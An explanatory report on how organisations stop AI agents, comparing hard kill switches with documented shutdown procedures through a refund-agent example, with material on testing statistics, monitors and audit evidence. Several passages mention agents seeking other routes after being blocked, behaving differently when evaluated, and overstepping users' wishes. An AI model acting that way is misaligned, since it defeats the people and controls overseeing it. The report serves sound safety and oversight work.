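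Three of the audits in 2020 rated between 61% and 67% of the controls they tested as effective. These figures are the closest the published cases come to a failure rate, but they don't show how often a kill switch fails when someone needs it. The auditors tested many kinds of control, and in at least one audit most of them were manual. Citigroup's controls were also poor enough that it was fined.

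Early critics of kill switches, quoted by Markets Media, expected firms to set limits too high to matter or the switches to act too slowly, and their objection has held up fairly well. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each order illustrates the first problem. So does its control on price movements, which suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders.

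### What carries over to AI agents

Every share order names a stock and a quantity, so a firm can apply the same limit to thousands of orders and cancel any that are still waiting by sending a message to a known exchange. An AI agent might send an email, change a customer record and make a payment within a minute. No single limit covers all of these, and each service has its own way to cancel an action, if it has one at all.

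The refund agent is more like a trading program than most agents are, because all its payments go through one service. But the most obvious trading limits, caps on size and speed, would not have stopped the wrong refunds its faulty prompt caused, because each was for the usual $60 and the agent paid at its usual rate. A better model is a control the SEC said Knight should have had, which compares the orders leaving a system with the orders that entered it. The shop's trigger for refunds without a matching return would work the same way.

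Article 12's duty to know who sent each order would apply to AI agents with little change. Knight lost time because its staff couldn't tell where the shares in a mixed account came from. A company whose agents all share one login would have similar trouble telling which agent took an action.

The difference between a block and a warning also matters for agents. If the shop's tool gateway warned the refund agent about a suspicious payment but let it continue, the model could disregard that in-band message. Sending the warning to a clerk instead would help only if the clerk had time to read it, which is doubtful at 120 refunds an hour.

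A hard block is harder to design for an AI agent than for a conventional trading program, because it has to cover every route to the same result. At Citigroup, one route to the market had a hard block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's normal trading volume, but the route the trader used did not. A conventional program sends its orders by the route its programmers chose, whereas an agent that meets a block may look for another way to finish its task, as OpenAI's agents did after they lost their first route to the internet.

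Recovery is usually easier in trading than for the refund shop, which has no market in which to buy back its payments. A trading firm can't cancel a completed purchase, but it can resell the shares and accept the loss. Knight's loss of $460 million and Citigroup's of $48 million were in effect the cost of these compensating actions.

Trading firms can also rely on exchanges to watch for abnormal orders and to close at the end of the day. An exchange noticed Citigroup's runaway order in 2021. An agent's email provider or database host may have no reason to watch for abnormal activity, and the agent may work all night. RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its algorithms whenever they are sending orders. If the refund shop adopted that rule, it would have to pay someone to watch the agent day and night or switch it off when the staff go home.

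## Does a hard stop give stronger assurance than a documented process?

A hard stop is usually more reliable than a documented process at cutting an agent off. It does much less to help a company notice a problem, decide to act and repair the damage, so installing a faster switch may barely change the company's losses. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a safeguard will work when needed, and even a flawless switch provides little of it if nobody presses it in time.

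### Why an engineered stop has the advantage

The refund shop's tool gateway can refuse the agent's next payment within a second of a stop order, while an engineer working through a checklist needs minutes. Nuclear regulators treat this difference as a reason to automate. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault appears, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The 30-minute figure is a design rule that ONR did not derive from measurements of how quickly people act.

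A hard stop with an automatic trigger doesn't depend on anyone's memory or nerve. Someone following a documented procedure has to remember that it exists, find the current version and be willing to halt a system that colleagues rely on.

People also become less attentive with repetition. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor replaced the command in one of these requests with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the user approved it. The 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check did equally well throughout.

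Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Approving a stream of routine requests also differs from responding to a rare alarm. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a person who watches an agent for hours will miss things a program would catch. The automatic check is an AI classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, so the study supports automatic detection more than it supports any particular way of stopping an agent.

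A hard stop is also easier to test. The shop's engineers could run a copy of the refund agent every night, trip the switch and time the shutdown. Testing a procedure takes several people's time, and a drill at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday is weak evidence of how they would respond at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

### What a switch can't do by itself

A kill switch is only as reliable as the person, rule or model that triggers it. It also blocks only the routes its designers knew about, so an agent might still issue refunds after the stop by using a payment key left over from testing. An engineer who notices the refunds can look for the cause and phone the payment service, even if no procedure mentions the key.

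Some security specialists favour stricter rules. Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, argues that many companies use one AI model to judge whether another's action is safe, so one guessing system checks another. He would replace this with a gate that allows only actions on a fixed list, and he has built a product that does so. A fixed rule is easier to test than a model's judgement, and text that fools a model can't change it. But such a list would have permitted the wrong refunds on the morning of the faulty prompt, because they looked like normal payments.

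Finally, people still have to do all the repair work after a switch stops an agent. Parnes also told Cybernews that a company has to prove afterwards what the agent did. Logs help prove this, but stopping the agent doesn't create them.

### How much harm each delay adds

A simple formula shows how these limits affect the loss:

**Harm = action rate × (detection time + decision time + action time) + queued actions**

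Harm here means the number of wrong actions that take effect. The action rate is the number of wrong actions per minute. Queued actions are those that will still go out after the agent halts unless someone cancels them.

Suppose on another morning the refund agent starts paying everyone who asks, at two refunds a minute. It has also scheduled 15 wrong refunds for later in the day. Staff take 3 minutes to notice, 12 minutes to agree on a halt and 1 minute to cut the agent off. The harm is 2 × (3 + 12 + 1) + 15 = 47 refunds, or $2,820, the same total as on the morning of the faulty prompt, but the agent reaches it in about half the time.

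The table shows what the shop would gain from different improvements.

| Arrangement | Minutes until the agent halts | Refunds paid by then | Queued refunds that go out | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide, and an engineer takes 1 minute to act | 16 | 32 | 15 | 47 | $2,820 |
| Staff decide, and a switch acts instantly | 15 | 30 | 15 | 45 | $2,700 |
| Staff decide, and an engineer also has the queue held | 16 | 32 | 0 | 32 | $1,920 |
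| An automatic trigger replaces the decision | 4 | 8 | 15 | 23 | $1,380 |
| An automatic trigger, with a stop that also holds the queue | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | $480 |

Making the switch instant prevents two refunds. One line in the written procedure, requiring a phone call to have the queue held, prevents 15, more than seven times as many. The automatic trigger prevents 24 because it removes 12 minutes of discussion. It can't remove the first 3 minutes because the warehouse data that reveal the missing returns take that long to arrive.

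A shop that planned like a nuclear plant would assume that staff do nothing useful for 30 minutes after the alert. With 3 minutes for detection and 1 for action, the agent would run for 34 minutes and the shop would lose 83 refunds, or $4,980. ONR accepts shorter times where the signal is clear and the response is simple. Its example is a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load and can make almost any fault safe by stopping the crane. The shop could similarly shorten its decision time with a rule that the duty manager halts the agent after ten mismatches and investigates later.

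The formula assumes that the rate is steady and that the stop works. An agent that creates sub-agents could speed up as it goes, so each minute of delay would do more harm than the last.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers express the reliability of a safeguard as its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. If a valve fails to close in one emergency out of 100, its probability of failure on demand is 0.01, and it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

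IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The ranges below come from Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Emergencies that get through |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
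| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These figures apply to safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year. For those that act more often or work continuously, such as a trigger that checks every refund, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. At SIL 1, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

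The chemical and oil industries also estimate how often people fail to respond. Their analysts list the separate layers of protection against an accident and credit each one with some reduction in risk. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as a layer, and the usual credit is a failure probability of 0.1, according to *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a paper for chemical engineers. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, uses the same threshold in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. A company that claims its alarm and operator together reduce risk by more than a factor of ten has to manage them as a full safety instrumented system, which requires more evidence.

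If the refund agent went badly wrong once a year, staff with a failure probability of 0.1 would fail to stop it about once a decade. A SIL 2 stop would fail once in 100 to 1,000 years. This difference is the closest we have to a number for the advantage that the hierarchy of controls gives to engineering, but the 0.1 figure for staff is a cautious convention, not a measured failure rate.

Staff also have to earn the credit. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists four conditions:

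- The person who responds must not be the one who caused the fault, so the shop couldn't count on the employee who edited the prompt.
- The person must be able to finish the response in the time available.
- The alarm must be clear, the steps written down and the operator trained.
- There must be evidence that the operator can reliably detect the problem and act in time.

A shutdown procedure that nobody has ever rehearsed would fail the last condition, however well someone had written it.

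### Why software can't simply claim a low number

A valve may stick because of corrosion or wear, and engineers can count how often valves of that type stick. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and these mistakes are in every copy from the first day but cause failures only under particular conditions. A kill switch could therefore work in a thousand drills and fail in the first real emergency because, for example, the agent had more sub-agents running than the programmer had allowed for.

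In its guidance on computer-based safety systems, ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest failure probability that a company can justify for any single system. Demonstrating even that by testing would take about 46,000 tests without a failure. The regulator also wants evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and an examination of the finished software by people independent of the supplier. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, likewise says that proving a safety integrity level (SIL) involves far more than calculating a failure rate.

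For the lowest of three safety classes, ONR starts from a claim of 0.1, which can improve to 0.01 at most if the evidence is good enough. So a computer-based safeguard in that class starts with the same figure as a trained operator answering an alarm.

Until a vendor supplies this kind of evidence for its kill switch, the shop has little reason to assume that the switch would succeed more often than a well-rehearsed engineer with a checklist, though it would probably be faster.

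### The interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. Earlier models used software mainly for convenience and had separate hardware interlocks that physically prevented a dangerous beam. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the Therac-25's designers removed many of these interlocks and left the safety checks to the software.

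The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that, in its successor, the Therac-25, contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The two machines come close to a natural experiment on independent stops, because they shared an error but only the Therac-20 had a safeguard outside the software that could catch it. The comparison is imperfect because the machines also differed in other ways.

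The Therac-25's instruments couldn't be relied on to reveal the problem either. At very high doses, the sensors that measured the beam became saturated and showed a low dose. Even with an excellent written procedure and a working stop button, an operator would have had no reason to use them.

The manufacturer's response to one accident shows how a safety figure can mislead. It blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then fitted a new design and claimed the machine was 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner suggest that the manufacturer may have calculated this number by combining the failure rate of the switch with those of other interlocks. The calculation left out the software, and more patients received overdoses.

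Regulators eventually insisted on protection that did not depend on the program. One addition was a hardware circuit that detected unsafe radiation and cut off the beam after a single pulse. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent is a spending cap that the payment service enforces from its own records. The cap would stop a runaway agent even if the shop's harness, gateway and dashboard all had faults.

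A backup that shares a fault with the main safeguard adds much less protection than it seems to. Suppose the shop's gateway stop fails one time in 100, and an engineer's attempt to revoke the credential by hand fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 1,000. But if both require the company's login service, and that service is down in one emergency out of 50, the agent keeps running in at least one emergency out of 50, which is at least 20 times as often as if the failures were independent.

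Full independence is becoming harder to find. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. For an AI agent, nearly every possible stop is software, so the practical aim is to use different software, run by different people under different logins.

### Which link limits the result

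A stop succeeds only if someone notices the problem in time, that person or a program decides to halt the agent, and the halt works. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps. The figures here are invented, but 0.90 for a manual cut-off matches the reliability usually credited to an operator, and 0.99 for an engineered one is at the boundary between safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2.

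| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Chance that the stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do everything by hand | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| A hard stop replaces the manual cut-off | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| An automatic trigger also replaces the decision | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Better monitoring raises detection as well | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The hard stop reduces failures of the cut-off from ten in 100 to one in 100, but the shop still fails to halt the agent in 29 incidents out of 100. Even with a perfect decision and a perfect switch, it would halt the agent in only 80, because it would not detect the other 20.

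Once it has the automatic trigger, the shop could spend its budget on a switch that fails only one time in 10,000, which would raise the overall chance from 78.4% to 79.2%. Improving detection from 80% to 81% instead would raise it to 79.4%.

An 80% chance of detection may be too optimistic for human monitoring. If a clerk noticed wrong refunds only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, a hard stop that relies on a human decision would have about a 12% chance of success. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows why the switch's reliability alone is a poor measure of assurance.

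### Fifty needless stops a day

A more sensitive trigger catches more harmful runs but also stops more harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which is harmful. If the trigger wrongly stops 0.5% of the harmless runs, it causes about 50 needless stops a day. Even if it never misses the harmful run, only one stop in 51 is justified, so staff who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time.

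Harmful runs are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber correct stops. The company could require two separate signals to agree before a stop. If their false alarms were independent, this would reduce needless stops to about one every four days. But if each signal catches 95% of harmful runs, also independently, the two together would catch only about 90%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a trigger of this kind, an earlier version of the automatic check in the tester study. A quick first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from employees' use of the agent, and missed 6.6% of actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. A slower second look at the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. The figure for misses comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be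 quite different.

The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each action. If every false alarm ended the session, a task with 200 such actions would have about a 55% chance of ending early because of one, assuming the alarms occurred independently.

### When people switch the safeguard off

Critics of sensitive triggers argue that people will bypass a trigger that causes too many needless stops. In a 2006 report, about 1,000 workplace-safety experts estimated that people had defeated the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines in Germany, either permanently or occasionally. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, says they did so partly to simplify or speed up their work. More recent DGUV surveys put the average at around 27%, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Both figures are estimates by people who visit factories rather than counts,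 but even the lower one is substantial.

Users of AI agents do much the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Permission requests are not emergency stops, but they interrupt work in a similar way.

Bypassing a hard stop can cancel out its reliability. If the shop's hard stop fails one time in 100 when active, but staff have bypassed it on a quarter of their agents, it fails in about 26% of emergencies. That is worse than the 10% failure rate that process-safety practice assumes for a trained operator.

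The usual reply is that a stop can have stages. According to ONR, nuclear plants can have a "High" alarm, which leaves the response to the operator, and a "High High" alarm, at which a safety system acts automatically. The refund shop could send a single suspicious claim to a clerk, slow the agent after five mismatches and halt it after ten.

This greatly reduces the time lost to false alarms. If each of the 50 needless stops took 15 minutes to clear, the company's agents would lose a total of 12.5 hours of work a day. If each false alarm instead sent one claim to a clerk for a five-minute review, the clerk would spend just over four hours a day on all 50, and the agents would keep working.

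Claude Code's automatic check blocks a suspicious action, tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. Anthropic says that letting the agent continue after a block makes false alarms tolerable, because each one leads to a retry instead of ending the session.

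Experiments by Check Point, a security company, suggest that milder measures can work as well as stricter ones. Suggesting a safe alternative to the agent prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any protection. ETN, a Finnish technology publication, notes that Check Point ran the experiments in a research setting, not on a commercial product. Check Point still recommends a kill switch as a last resort, and an immediate automatic stop if an attacker has taken control of an agent.

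An attacker who knows the thresholds for a graduated stop can stay just below them, and an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task may eventually find one that the check doesn't recognise. The shop therefore needs some conditions that trigger a full stop at once, such as a payment to an account on a fraud list.

It also helps to decide who can undo an automatic stop. ONR expects operators to be able to start a safety system early but not to switch it off while the signal that triggered it persists. The same rule at the shop would prevent a hurried manager from restarting the agent during a real incident. But it would also keep the agent off during a false alarm until someone corrected the faulty data, so the rule suits the last threshold better than the first.

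### Fast or slow, clear or ambiguous

The best arrangement depends on how quickly the harm builds up and how easily a program can recognise it.

| Kind of harm | Example at the refund shop | What to rely on first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and clear | The agent pays the same claim again and again | An automatic hard stop |
| Fast but ambiguous | Refunds triple on the day after a holiday | An automatic slowdown while a manager investigates |
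| Slow and clear | The agent accepts an expired returns code a few times a week | A person, who can correct the rule without a halt |
| Slow and ambiguous | The agent rejects more claims from one neighbourhood | A documented review |
| Complete in a single step | The agent submits a file of 1,000 refunds | A limit or an approval before the action |

Whether a harm counts as fast depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If the shop will accept a loss of $1,800, or 30 refunds, and 15 are already in the queue, the agent can make 15 more. At two refunds a minute, that leaves seven and a half minutes to detect the problem, decide and act. The automatic trigger halts the agent in 4 minutes, which is within the limit, but staff who need 3 minutes to notice and 12 to agree would be too late, however good their switch is.

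A hard stop's speed matters little for slow harm, such as the drift described earlier. In these cases, a documented process provides better assurance if someone carries out its checks.

Ambiguous harm is difficult for both a hard stop and a documented process. A rule broad enough to catch every case will also stop a lot of legitimate work, while a person may take too long to decide. Anthropic's advice on its automatic check reflects this. It recommends the check over no review, and over the inattentive clicking it found in most users, but still tells people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

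The number of needless stops worth accepting depends on the size of the possible loss and whether anyone can reverse it. In the example with 10,000 runs a day, the company must accept 50 needless stops to catch one harmful run. If that run would have cost $2,820, stopping on every alarm saves money only when a needless stop costs less than about $56. The limit is lower if the company can recover most of the money afterwards. For an agent that could send out $60,000 in a single file, with no way to recover it, the limit rises to $1,200, provided the trigger acts before the file goes out.

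## How can an organisation show that its stop works?

The refund shop needs about 300 successful tests under varied conditions to claim that its hard stop fails less than one time in 100. It could run these in a month by stopping a copy of the agent ten times a night. It is harder to show that the shutdown procedure works, because the shop can hold only a few drills a year.

### Testing the hard stop

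The copy runs against a simulated payment service that records refunds without moving money. The copy needs the same harness, permissions and kinds of credential as the live agent, or the results may not apply to the live agent.

Engineers first give the copy a realistic load. They feed it enough claims to produce two refunds a minute, and in some tests four, to imitate a busy day. They also start two sub-agents, schedule a job for later and let refunds build up in the payment queue, because a stop that works on an idle agent may miss all of these.

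They also need a comparison run in which nobody triggers the stop, to confirm that the agent would have kept paying. Lee and colleagues made an equivalent comparison when they tested halting texts. With no text on the page, GPT-5.2 completed 38% of the harmful tasks and refused the rest. Without that comparison, the researchers could have attributed those refusals to the texts.

Someone outside the team then triggers the stop without telling the engineers on duty when it will happen, because they might otherwise clear the queue or close spare sessions first. The agent's inputs shouldn't mention a test either, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

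The engineers calculate the time to halt from the last refund in the payment service's records, because the dashboard may show only that the switch has sent its command. In this invented test, the dashboard and the payment records differ by almost 25 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:15:00 | The tester gives the order, with 30 refunds in the queue |
| 14:15:02 | The dashboard shows the agent as stopped |
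| 14:20:00 | The payment service releases the 30 queued refunds |
| 14:31:00 | A sub-agent with its own token submits one more refund |
| 14:40:00 | The payment service releases that refund |

The dashboard recorded a stop time of two seconds, but the payment records show that the stop took 25 minutes, during which 31 refunds worth $1,860 went out.

Next, the engineers look for anything still active. They try every credential the agent and its sub-agents held, and repeat this for several minutes, because in Leon's tests a deleted key could fail on one request and work on another. The list of keys should come from the payment service, since the shop's own list won't include a key that a developer forgot. The engineers also search for running processes and scheduled jobs. They have to keep watching for longer than the longest-lived credential lasts, which is over an hour for 60-minute tokens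 or over five minutes for a five-minute lease. For a job set for midnight, they can move the test system's clock forward.

Finally, they try to restart the agent. They reboot the server, let the supervising software try to relaunch the agent, and ask an unauthorised employee to restart it. All of these attempts should fail. An authorised restart should then succeed, and the agent should not pay any claim twice.

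The shop should decide before the test what counts as a failure, such as a refund issued after the target time, a credential that still works, or an unauthorised restart that succeeds. The average stopping time is a poor measure. If 29 stops take 3 seconds each and one takes 20 minutes, the average is 43 seconds, which is within a one-minute target even though the slow stop could allow 40 refunds.

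The automatic trigger has to be tested separately, because a stop ordered by a person doesn't use it. Engineers feed in claims without matching returns and count how many refunds the agent pays before the trigger halts it. They also feed in a harmless surge with late warehouse scans to see whether it causes a false trip. The six agencies recommend chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system. Crashing the tool gateway, for instance, would show whether it is fail-closed.

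Even a good copy differs from the live system. Some trading firms that the FCA reviewed sent small pilot trades to the live market to check that an algorithm behaved as expected. The shop could similarly stop the live agent for ten minutes on a quiet morning, which would delay about 20 claims.

### What 30 or 300 clean tests prove

Passing 30 independent tests in a row is good evidence that a stop's true failure rate is below 10%. A stop that failed one time in ten would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

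More generally, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate is the value that satisfies

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For all but small *n*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean tests | Upper bound by the 3/n rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
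| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The actual failure rate may be far lower than this bound. The earlier figure of 46,000 clean tests for a failure probability of 0.0001 is based on a stricter confidence level of 99%, for which the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

If one test fails, the number the shop needs in total rises to 46 to support "below 10%" and 473 to support "below 1%". If the engineers fix the fault, they have to start counting again because they have changed the stop. They also can't exclude a failed test by blaming it on a network glitch, since a glitch might also happen during a real emergency.

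These figures assume that the tests are independent, and repeats of one scenario aren't. Suppose a programming mistake makes the stop miss the fourth sub-agent. The shop could pass 300 tests with two sub-agents without detecting the mistake. Repetition reveals random faults, such as an occasional lost message, but not faults that occur only under untested conditions. If the 300 tests consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the outcome depends only on the scenario, the shop has in effect run ten tests, which support a failure rate below 26%.

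The engineers should therefore draw the conditions for each test at random from a long list. The list could include the number of sub-agents, the length of the queue, the age of the tokens, the server, and whether the login service is working. The six agencies similarly advise varying an agent's tools, models and access, whether other agents are present, and when the evaluation takes place. But the bound applies only to emergencies that resemble the conditions on the list.

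### When to test again

A new tool can give the agent a way to act that the stop doesn't block. If the shop lets the agent issue gift cards through a separate service, a block on refunds won't stop the gift cards. A new permission might let the agent edit the switch. A new model might delegate work to more sub-agents or retry blocked payments more persistently. Tests run before such a change don't show whether the stop works after it.

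EU financial rules already require firms to retest a trading algorithm after every material change, as ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains. The non-binding briefing gives examples of changes that should make a firm consider retesting, including new kill-switch logic, a different outside provider and a retrained machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody tests. According to the FCA, some firms check whether staff have wrongly classed a material change as minor.

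*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, lets an auditor skip the yearly test of a fully automated control. The auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed since the last test, and the company's general controls over its programs must be effective. This exemption suits an interest calculation better than an agent's kill switch, because the agent may be very different from last year's even if the switch's code is the same.

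Frequent changes also limit what the shop can prove. If it updates the agent every two weeks and runs ten tests a night, it gets at most 140 clean tests on each version, enough to support a claim that the stop fails less than about 2% of the time. To support a stronger claim, it could run more tests each night or change the agent less often.

### Drilling the procedure

A drill tests people, so it should start the way an incident might. For example, the organiser phones the support line at 2:10 on a Sunday morning and reports refunds for parcels that never came back. Nobody on the rota knows about the drill. An observer records when someone with authority answers, when that person decides, and when the payment service confirms that it can hold the queue.

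Suppose the duty manager doesn't answer, the on-call engineer picks up at 2:19 and orders a halt at 2:25, and the agent stops at 2:26. In a real incident, the agent would have paid 32 refunds, worth $1,920, in those 16 minutes. Reaching someone took nine of the minutes, and a second phone number might have shortened that delay.

The organiser should sometimes base the drill on a false alarm, such as a broken warehouse scanner. If halting is always the right answer, staff learn to halt without checking, and the drill no longer tests their judgement. The organiser also has to decide beforehand whether the order will stop the live agent or only the copy.

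The second half of the drill covers recovery. Staff restore the order database from its backup onto a spare machine, time the work and check that the records are complete. They then receive a list of 60 refunds, 47 of them wrong, and use the warehouse scans to identify the wrong ones. If that takes longer than the time until the next release, the shop will either pay some wrong refunds or hold back legitimate ones.

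Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none, because they happen too rarely to show a low failure rate as automated tests can. Four clean drills in a year leave an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, and at that pace an organisation would need seven and a half years to complete 30 drills. By then, most of the staff may have changed.

### What an auditor should accept

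The PCAOB standard ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. The standard covers financial reporting, but the same order makes sense for a kill switch. It suggests the following ranking of what the shop could offer, from weakest to strongest.

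| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Someone has planned for a stop | Whether anyone can carry it out |
| Named owner | A particular person is responsible | Whether that person is reachable and has access |
| Configuration record | The switch existed and was connected on a given date | Whether it works under load |
| Drill report | Staff carried out the steps, and how long they took | How they would handle a different incident |
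| Measured test by someone independent | The time to the last refund under stated conditions | Conditions nobody tested, and later changes |

The ranking is approximate because the items cover different parts of a stop. Even a perfect technical test doesn't show who would answer the phone on a Sunday, so an auditor should also ask for a drill report.

Having no incidents doesn't show that a shop's stop works, because the refund agent may never have needed stopping. The PCAOB applies the same reasoning to financial controls, where an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors and has to test it directly.

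Under the same standard, an auditor's report on an outside service is not evidence that the service's controls work unless it includes tests and their results. A vendor's certificate that only describes a kill switch would not meet that requirement. Weak evidence from suppliers is also a problem outside AI. The FCA found that trading firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests.

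The organisation also has to keep records, because an outsider can't check a test that nobody wrote down. Some firms in the FCA's review tested their algorithms without formal written procedures, and poorly defined procedures sometimes led to poor records. Other firms had external auditors review their self-assessments. These reviews often produced recommendations, which the firms then tracked.

### Few published results

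No company seems to have published a series of measured stop tests on its own business agents. The tests by Lee and colleagues and by Leon didn't cover this, and OpenAI has not released a record of the tests behind its 35-second figure. The six agencies tell organisations to test their response plans and teams regularly but don't explain how to run a drill. They also caution that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving and only partly capture real conditions.

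Survey results suggest that few organisations test their stop regularly. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them in 2026. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026). *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) adds that 39% didn't know whether such a process existed, and 56% didn't know how long a halt would take.

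In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. Among European respondents, 21% expected to do so within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

ISACA sells training and credentials in this field, and the answers are individuals' beliefs, not measurements. Some who answered "don't know" may have colleagues who do. But auditors and security staff are among the people most likely to have seen a test report if one existed.

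Perez used two AI models from different companies to classify reports of harm from AI systems. The models labelled roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept as having no stop. In most cases where an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the technical means to stop it were missing. These results show how rarely anyone stopped a harmful system, but not how often a tested stop fails.

### A specification for the refund agent

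The specification below combines both kinds of stop. It keeps the earlier limit of $600, or ten refunds, after a stop order. To stay within that limit, the shop has the payment service release refunds every five minutes instead of every twenty, so the queue never holds more than ten at the usual rate.

It also obtains a command that holds the queue without needing the payment service's agreement. ESMA similarly aims for firms to be able to suspend outsourced trading algorithms without the provider's consent or help.

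The shop has to decide for itself how often to test its stop. The yearly review required of trading firms would be too infrequent for an agent whose prompt or model may change every few weeks.

| Item | Specification for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | After five refunds in an hour without a matching return, slow the agent to ten refunds an hour. After ten, halt it. Halt it at once if it pays an account on the fraud list or pays the same claim twice. |
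| Human triggers | Any support employee may pause the agent. The duty manager may order a full stop, as may the on-call engineer if the manager doesn't answer within five minutes. They halt the agent if nobody can show within five minutes that an alert is false. |
| First layer | The tool gateway refuses all payments as soon as the order arrives, and also if the gateway itself fails. The same order holds the payment queue. |
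| Second layer | The harness has 30 seconds to record where it stopped, then the operating system ends it. The engineer revokes the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents and blocks a relaunch. |
| Third layer | The payment service enforces a five-minute lease and a cap of 240 refunds an hour from its own records. Staff can also phone the service if the shop's login system is down. |
| Target time to halt | The last refund leaves within 60 seconds of the order, and no more than ten leave after it. |
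| Owner | The head of operations owns the specification, signs the test results and keeps the contact list current. |
| Rollback plan | Save the evidence, then restore the last tested prompt, model and tools. Cancel wrong refunds in the queue, recall those still pending and seek repayment of the rest. Correct the order database entry by entry. |
| Restart | The restored agent passes a test on the disputed claims, and an engineer tests the stop. A manager who didn't make the faulty change approves the restart, and a clerk approves the first 100 refunds. |
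| Test interval | Ten varied stops a night on a copy. Every quarter, one stop of the live agent and one unannounced drill with a restore from backup, at least half of the drills outside office hours. Every year, a measured test by an outsider. |
| Retest after changes | 30 clean tests before a new model, prompt, tool or permission goes live, and 300 if the change affects the stop itself. |
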